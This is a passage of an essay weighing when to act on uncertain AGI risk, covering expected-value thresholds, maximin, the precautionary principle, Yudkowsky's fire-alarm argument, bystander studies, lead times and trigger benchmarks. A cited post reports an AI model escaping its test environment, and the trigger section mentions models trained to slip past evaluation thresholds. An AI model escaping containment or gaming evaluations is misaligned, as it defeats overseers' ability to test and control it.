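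The formula gives an answer about the ban, because the two figures average 5.05 per cent, but almost all of that average comes from the higher figure. If this person lowered their credence in 10 per cent from a half to a quarter, the average would fall to about 2.6 per cent and the answer would change. Nobody can defend choosing one of these credences over the other, so a government would be reckless to base a $50 trillion decision on that choice. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about the most expensive measures, but their objection is much weaker against cheap ones. They recommend policies that fit a wide range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

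### Rules that need no probabilities

If the probabilities are so unreliable, we could look for a rule that doesn't use them. The best known is maximin, which recommends the option with the least bad worst outcome. Maximin is also one form of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require protection against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm likely.

The example with a loss of 1,000,000 shows how extreme maximin is. A precaution that costs 100 and reduces the loss by 1 per cent lowers the worst-case total from 1,000,000 to 990,100, so maximin recommends it, as it would at any cost below 10,000. The threshold formula gives the same limit when the danger is certain, so a person who follows maximin treats a danger of unknown probability as if it were sure to happen.

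If the precaution makes the loss less likely instead of smaller, maximin gives the opposite answer. The worst outcome is then that people take the precaution, losing 100, and the disaster happens anyway, for a total loss of 1,000,100. Maximin therefore rules out the precaution, however small the loss from taking it. Most proposals for dealing with AGI, including safety research, are of this kind because they don't guarantee survival. A worst-case rule could at most support a measure that reliably removed the danger, such as a ban that nobody could break.

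In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed four conditions under which a worst-case rule is reasonable. He adapted three from John Rawls's theory of justice and added the fourth.

- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care fairly little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that they can't accept.
- The feared outcomes are realistic.

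AGI arguably meets the condition about probabilities, and it certainly meets the one about unacceptable outcomes if extinction is a realistic possibility. But deciding what counts as realistic still requires a rough estimate of probability, because the test has to rule out the stranger's magic without also ruling out AGI.

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. AGI might speed up the discovery of treatments for cancer and dementia, and people who have those diseases, or expect to get them, care very much about that. Bengio answers that it may be worth finding a cure a bit later to control the risks first. This may well be right, but it requires comparing a benefit with a danger, which the worst-case rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

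The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. If we must avoid anything that might cause serious harm, we can't build AGI, because it could kill people, and we can't delay it, because people could die of diseases it would have cured. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, he thinks the principle still seems to give clear advice because people hate losses more than they enjoy equal gains, so they notice what a new technology might destroy and pay less attention to the benefits they would miss. Many also assume that natural things are safer, though some, such as tobacco, are harmful.

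Sunstein's objection defeats a rule that looks only for possible harms, but it doesn't defeat precaution in general, because we can count the missed benefits as part of the cost. Suppose AGI would save a million lives a year, so that a year's delay costs a million lives. There are about eight billion people to protect, so the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. If the chance of extinction from AGI is 5 per cent, a year of extra safety work would have to remove more than a quarter of 1 per cent of the danger. (The figures are again invented.)

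This calculation leaves out the chance that AGI arrives, and it can do so because both the danger and the missed benefits depend on AGI arriving. Let $a$ be the chance of arrival, $h$ the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives, and $B$ the benefit that the delay would cost. The delay is worth it when

$$a \times h \times r \times L > a \times B$$

and $a$ cancels. So someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely can't use that belief alone to argue against such a delay, because the delay probably won't cost anything. In practice, a law that slowed AGI would also hold back weaker AI systems, whose benefits don't depend on AGI, and the chance of arrival matters again for that part of the cost.

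### One decision or the whole series

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises another difficulty for the precautionary principle. Her paper *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) responds to Cappelen and colleagues, who hoped that humanity might agree to ban dangerous AI. She takes the principle to be, roughly, that we should not choose a policy with a large enough chance of very serious harm. Whether it forbids AI development then depends on how much of that development we consider at once.

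Say that developers release a hundred models, each slightly more capable than the last, and that each adds a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the principle forbids anything with a chance of more than 1 per cent, it permits every release. But the chance of at least one catastrophe over the whole series is

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%$$

and the principle forbids that. Vredenburgh argues that nothing in the principle determines which of these to consider. Since politicians tend to think about the near future, as they have with climate change, she doubts that they will choose the longer view.

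She adds that some dangers build up without being visible in any single decision. For decades before the last financial crisis, banks kept less and less cash in reserve, and the system could still absorb shocks until it passed a point where it couldn't. Societies might likewise become fragile as they connect AI systems to more and more institutions. Central banks now test how banks would cope with sudden losses, and Vredenburgh suggests that people need similar ways to measure how vulnerable their institutions are to AI.

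Cappelen and colleagues agree with her about politics, and add that a European ban would do little if America and China carried on. But they think an ideal decision-maker could apply the principle correctly. Such a person would count later risks against the present decision, because this year's development makes next year's more likely as society comes to depend on AI and can't easily go back. They also argue that as the risk grows each year, it must at some point pass the level the principle allows, even if nobody can tell exactly when.

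Cappelen and colleagues are right that any sensible rule should include later risks. But their claim about passing a level doesn't answer Vredenburgh. In the example, no single release comes near a 1 per cent risk, so the risk passes that level only if we add the releases together. Cappelen and colleagues chose to look at the whole series, which may be the right choice, but Vredenburgh was asking why the principle requires it.

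The threshold formula largely avoids this problem because it has no fixed level of risk to pass. It compares each release's benefits with the risk that release adds. If the benefits of every release are greater than the expected loss from its own 0.1 per cent risk, then the benefits of all hundred are greater than the expected loss from the combined 9.5 per cent. A decision-maker who considers the releases one at a time will therefore reach the same answer as one who considers them all together, as long as both count the effects of each release on the next. But both need an estimate of how much risk a release adds, and the precautionary principle was meant to make such estimates unnecessary.

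## Whether to wait for a clearer sign

Someone can agree that AGI deserves attention and still want to wait. In a few years people will know more about how an AGI would work, so they will waste less effort on safety research. If current methods stall, they may not need the research at all. Waiting makes sense if a clear sign will come early enough to leave people time to act.

### The missing fire alarm

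Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay that no such sign will come. He began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Of those who sat alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke. Of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care, only 10 per cent did. Latané and Darley also tried groups of three ordinary students, and in only three of the eight groups did anyone report it. If each student had been as likely to act as a student alone, someone would have done so in nearly every group:

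$$1 - 0.25^3 \approx 0.98$$

Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky. Each person tries to seem calm while glancing at the others, who are also trying to seem calm. He thinks a fire alarm lets people leave without losing face because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. It does this even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door.

He expects many signs that AGI is approaching but no clear alarm, partly because any achievement can be explained either by progress in AI or by the task needing less general intelligence than people had thought. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned both. The first impressive tasks that machines manage will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so a critic can always say that the task was easy.

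Experts may not recognise the signs either. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. Most of them agreed that AGI was very far off. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers, one of which was that a robot could not put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them.

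He also suggests a test for people who feel too uncertain to act. They imagine that everyone else shares their current estimate of when AGI will arrive and approves of acting on it. If they would then act without hesitation, uncertainty about the date was not what held them back.

This is a good test of motives, but it doesn't show what the estimate should be. The lack of a future alarm removes one reason for waiting, the hope that everyone will eventually agree. It doesn't affect the other reasons, or make AGI more likely or more dangerous.

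### How well the experiment holds up

Grace (2021), who helps run AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms*. She accepts that people respond more slowly to danger when they are with others, but doubts that fire alarms solve the problem, because people often ignore them. In 1979 a fire at a Woolworths shop in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks that when people do leave a building, they often leave because someone in authority expects them to or because the noise is unbearable.

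An experiment with a real alarm supports her. Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, tested 150 people, half in a laboratory and half in a virtual copy of it. The fire alarm went off ten minutes into a picture-matching task. Of the 50 people who were alone, 26 left, compared with 9 of the 50 whose companion ignored the alarm and 38 of the 50 whose companion walked out. The effect was larger in the real room, where the published odds imply that 17 of 25 people left when alone, 3 of 25 with a passive companion and 23 of 25 with an active one.

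So the influence of other people replicates well, but the alarm didn't stop people from being influenced. A smaller experiment in 2026 had a similar result. *Physiological Arousal or Social Influence*, by Adetooto, Woo and colleagues, found that a companion's behaviour predicted whether people left, while heart rate and other bodily signs of fear did not. The experiment had only 22 participants, too few to rule out a modest effect of fear.

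On average, the presence of other people has a much smaller effect than the smoke experiment suggests. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from over 7,700 people, mostly about helping others rather than escaping. The presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. An effect of that size would lower a response rate of 75 per cent to roughly 63 per cent, far above the 10 per cent seen in the smoke experiment.

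The effect also shrinks when the danger is obvious. The British Psychological Society describes a staged assault on a woman. When the attacker was small, 50 per cent of people went to help if they were alone, but only 6 per cent did if someone was with them. When the attacker was large and frightening, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent. This fits Yudkowsky's worry quite well, since the signs of danger from AGI are more like the case of the small attacker, where the danger was ambiguous.

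Embarrassment may not be the right explanation, though. Barleben and O'Mahony's *Bystander Effect* describes another of Latané and Darley's experiments, in which students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. They were slower to report it when they believed more people were listening, even though nobody could see what they did. Grace points out that fear of looking foolish doesn't easily explain this. Students in the smoke experiment said they had taken the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, or in two cases for a truth gas. They didn't say they had hidden their fear.

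Grace mainly disagrees about what happens without an alarm. She thinks concern usually builds in steps, as when one person mentions an odd smell, another agrees, and someone goes to look. Scientists worried about damage to the ozone layer, and about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, before any single event had convinced everyone. A society also has far more people than a smoky room. An article also called *Bystander Effect* reports that in real incidents, a larger crowd makes it more likely that somebody helps, although each person may be more hesitant.

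Grace therefore rejects the choice between acting now and waiting forever. People can respond to the evidence as it accumulates, while correcting for a bias towards seeming relaxed. Her advice is better than Yudkowsky's if the evidence accumulates slowly enough for society to keep up, but she doubts that it will in the case of AI.

### The warnings of 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May, Bengio, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

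Yudkowsky wrongly expected the heads of major research groups to ridicule such fears almost until the end. Grace had suggested that a warning from someone like Stephen Hawking is more like a fire alarm than any technical result is, because a respected person takes responsibility for the judgement. By her standard, the 2023 statement was about as close to an alarm as anyone could expect.

It had some effect. Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November, and several governments set up institutes to test models. But the leading companies didn't pause, and in September 2026 the American government's review of new models was still voluntary. By then some company heads were calling for a slower pace, while others claimed that AGI had arrived.

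Much as Yudkowsky predicted, most people have not treated technical results as a signal that AGI is imminent, even when models passed tests that had been proposed as such signs. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that some people did see ChatGPT's release as partly an alarm, since it drew attention to AI and to safety.

Some people have decided for themselves when to act. In *Pulling the Fire Alarm* (2026), a software engineer lists the events that made them decide to act, including being told at work to stop writing code by hand and an AI model's escape from its test environment. The engineer planned to quadruple some very small donations and perhaps start a local campaign group. They doubted that any event would be a signal for everyone.

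A fire alarm also comes with an agreed response, which is to leave the building. Grace observes that even the bombing of Hiroshima, which showed the whole world the danger of nuclear weapons, didn't settle how to respond. Similarly, the warnings about AI made it respectable to discuss the danger, but people who took them seriously still disagreed about whether to do more research, stop development, or build the technology first in the hope of building it safely.

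### Lead time

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, compares AGI to aliens who email us to say they will arrive in fifty years. Nobody would suggest doing nothing until they were closer. Yudkowsky adds that anyone who did suggest it should at least have a timetable for what to start when, and that someone without one is probably procrastinating.

The aliens in the example are certain to come on a known date, so their case is easier than that of AGI. But lead time, the interval between starting a precaution and having it ready, matters in both cases. Institutions are slow, as Bengio has stressed. The European Union's AI Act was proposed in April 2021 and came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, and because a draft already existed, legislators could add rules for general-purpose models to it instead of starting again.

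A precaution with a long lead time has to be ready before AGI arrives, so the early part of the arrival distribution matters most. Suppose a treaty would take thirteen years to negotiate and put into effect. If governments began at the end of 2026, they would finish around 2039. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts implied about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by then, and about 40 per cent by 2050. Between those dates, each year's delay adds about

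$$\frac{40 - 20}{11} \approx 1.8$$

percentage points to the chance that AGI arrives before the treaty is ready.

The same figures give a price for delaying research. Take the earlier invented programme, which costs $1 billion and removes 1 per cent of an $8 quadrillion loss. Assume that it also takes thirteen years, is useless if AGI comes first, and that AGI has a 5 per cent chance of causing the loss. A year's delay then costs

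$$0.018 \times 0.05 \times 0.01 \times \$8 \text{ quadrillion} \approx \$72 \text{ billion}$$

in expected losses, so saving money is no reason to wait.

The prospect of better knowledge is a much stronger reason to wait. On the experts' figures, the chance that AGI arrives after the programme finishes but before 2100 is about 60 per cent. Starting a year later lowers this to 58.2 per cent, a relative fall of only 3 per cent. Waiting would be worthwhile if researchers who started then could use their better understanding of the technology to remove 3.1 per cent more of the danger. They might well do so in a field that changes this fast.

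But people rarely have to choose between research now and research later. A programme that starts now can change direction when new models appear, and later researchers will learn some of what they need to know from earlier attempts. The argument for waiting is strongest for projects that people can do only once, or that commit them to a design. It could be a good reason not to write detailed technical standards for a machine nobody has built.

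### Planning by the 10 per cent date

*AI Risk timelines* (2026), a forum post, proposes ignoring the median date for AGI and setting the deadline for preventing a catastrophe at the date when the probability of AGI reaches 10 per cent. An engineer who planned to finish a flood wall by the median date of the next great flood would be too late half the time.

This rule takes account of uncertainty that the median hides. Consider two people whose median is thirty years, with the narrower and wider lognormal distributions used earlier ($\sigma$ of 0.5 and 1). Their 10 per cent dates are

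$$30\,e^{-1.28 \times 0.5} \approx 15.8 \quad\text{and}\quad 30\,e^{-1.28 \times 1} \approx 8.3$$

years away. If a precaution takes ten years to prepare, the first person can wait almost six years before starting, but the second is already nearly two years late.

The post gives AGI about a 10 per cent chance of arriving before 2027 and concludes that the world urgently needs a treaty to stop AGI development. The estimate comes from a range published by a site that combines forecasts from Metaculus and two prediction markets. One commenter objected that some of the forecast questions don't describe a dangerous system. Metaculus's "weak AGI" has to pass a version of the Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, and learn an old video game. The post's defender replied that a single system has to do all four, so it would have to be general.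 But as the commenter pointed out, the rules don't prevent a developer from training one network on those four tasks.

Another commenter thought the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 was much less than 1 in 10,000. Disagreements like this are a serious problem for the rule because it depends on the chance that AGI arrives early, the part of the forecast with the least evidence.

The 10 per cent date can also keep moving. If someone gives AGI a constant 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, that date is always about two years away. On this view, there is a 60 per cent chance that ten years will pass without AGI. In that case, five such dates would have passed, and the public would probably remember them as false alarms, even though each would have been a reasonable estimate.

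There is also no reason why the right figure should be 10 per cent for every precaution. That is far too high for an easy precaution, since even a 2 per cent chance of AGI arriving before it is in place may be unacceptable. The chance of arrival is not enough by itself to decide whether to impose a ban. The useful part of the proposal is its advice to work backwards from an early date instead of the median.

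### What false alarms cost

Grace once had to leave an Oxford dormitory for so many fire alarms in quick succession that by the last one she was fairly unconcerned about fire. Tornado warnings provide better evidence that false alarms make people take later ones less seriously. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found more deaths and injuries in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by between 12 and 29 per cent. Simmons and Sutter allowed for many of the other differences between areas that affect casualties.

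People learn within hours whether a tornado warning was false, whereas a warning that AGI might arrive within ten years can't fail until the ten years are over. Even then, how much credibility the person should lose depends on the probability they gave. Suppose someone warns on five separate occasions of a 10 per cent danger, and nothing happens. The chance of that was

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

so a listener should shift towards someone who denied any danger by a factor of only about 1.7. If the five warnings had each given a probability of 90 per cent, the factor would be 100,000. People who warn of AGI can therefore protect their credibility by stating a probability, though many listeners will remember only that they predicted a disaster.

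Talk of extinction may also draw attention away from harms AI already does, such as discrimination and false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence that the public can worry about both, but it doesn't show that a minister or a regulator with a small staff can deal with both.

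Alarm about AI can also help the companies that build it. A claim that a product may soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity also advertises its power, and investors may respond by funding faster development. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that writings about AI doom helped inspire Sam Altman to found OpenAI. If so, early warnings meant to make AI safer may have sped up its development.

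The same article describes an attack that some members of the public celebrated and people in AI safety condemned. Transformer argues that the attack may have been foreseeable, because a technical community sounded the alarm before building a broad coalition to turn people's anger into political action. One attack is too little evidence to establish this, but any alarm clearly risks leaving people frightened and with no lawful way to help.

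Finally, a government in a hurry may write a bad law. If it regulates models by how much computing their training used, for instance, companies may soon reach the same abilities with less. The law can then burden harmless systems and miss dangerous ones, and people who paid to comply with it may resist a better law later.

These costs come mostly from loud warnings and binding rules, so they are a weak reason to put off testing and research.

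### Agreed trigger points

Grace points out that people build fire alarms and decide in advance what to do when they sound. A dean can then require students to leave their dormitory without having to look frightened each time the alarm goes off. Grace suggests doing the same for AI by choosing measurable benchmarks, getting respected authorities to agree on the precautions that should follow when systems reach them, and publishing how close the latest systems are. *security mindset fire alarms and trigger signatures* likewise discusses what an early-warning system for AGI could borrow from the design of real alarms.

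The result of such a test must not depend on who runs it. Suppose governments had agreed to act when a model scored 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Astra passed that mark in one harness and fell far short of it in another, so governments would have spent the autumn of 2026 arguing about whether it had met the threshold. An agreement therefore has to specify the harness, the number of attempts and an independent tester. Companies will also have a reason to train models in ways the test doesn't detect, or to stop just short of the score that triggers action.

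A trigger also has to come early enough. Suppose people decide that a law must be in force before AI reaches a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, and the law takes five years to pass. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, there are nearly 17 doublings in five years, so legislators would have to begin when the horizon was

$$\frac{2000 \text{ hours}}{2^{60/3.6}} \approx 69 \text{ seconds}$$

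Hardly anyone would consider a machine that can do one-minute tasks a reason to legislate. At the older doubling time of 196 days, the trigger for legislating would be tasks of about three hours. The best public models can do tasks of up to 27 hours, which exceeds both lengths.

Triggers are therefore of little use for starting slow work. They suit steps that people can take within days or weeks, such as inspecting a laboratory, suspending a training run or bringing an already drafted law into force. So a government can draft a law and train inspectors while the probability of danger is only modest, since this work is slow and costs little, and wait for more evidence before deciding whether an expensive pause is justified.

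The table compares the main responses by what people would lose if the danger never came, how easily they could undo each one, and how well the case for it holds up under uncertainty.

| Response | Loss if the alarm is false | How reversible it is | Uncertainty it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring new models | small, since the results are useful anyway | stops whenever funding stops | almost any, and most useful when people know least |
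| Research on controlling AI | money and skilled people's time | easy to redirect | estimates that differ a hundredfold, if even the lowest is above a tiny threshold |
| Laws and treaties drafted in advance, with triggers | officials' time, and perhaps a badly chosen trigger | easy until the trigger, harder afterwards | wide disagreement about dates, if arrival within the lead time is a real possibility |
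| A pause in development | delayed benefits, and perhaps an advantage for rivals who continue | possible to lift, but the lost time is gone | little, since reasonable estimates need to stay above the threshold and rivals need to join |

A short pause would sacrifice less than a lasting ban, but it would also remove less of the danger unless people used the time to make systems safer. If nobody learned anything during a six-month pause, it would mostly delay the same danger by six months.

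However, reversibility doesn't always favour waiting for a clearer sign. Governments can lift a pause, but nobody can recall a model once people around the world have copied it, or undo a catastrophe. If a release could not be taken back and a few more weeks of testing would reveal much of what people need to know, a short delay could be worthwhile even if the probability of danger were far too low to justify stopping the whole field.
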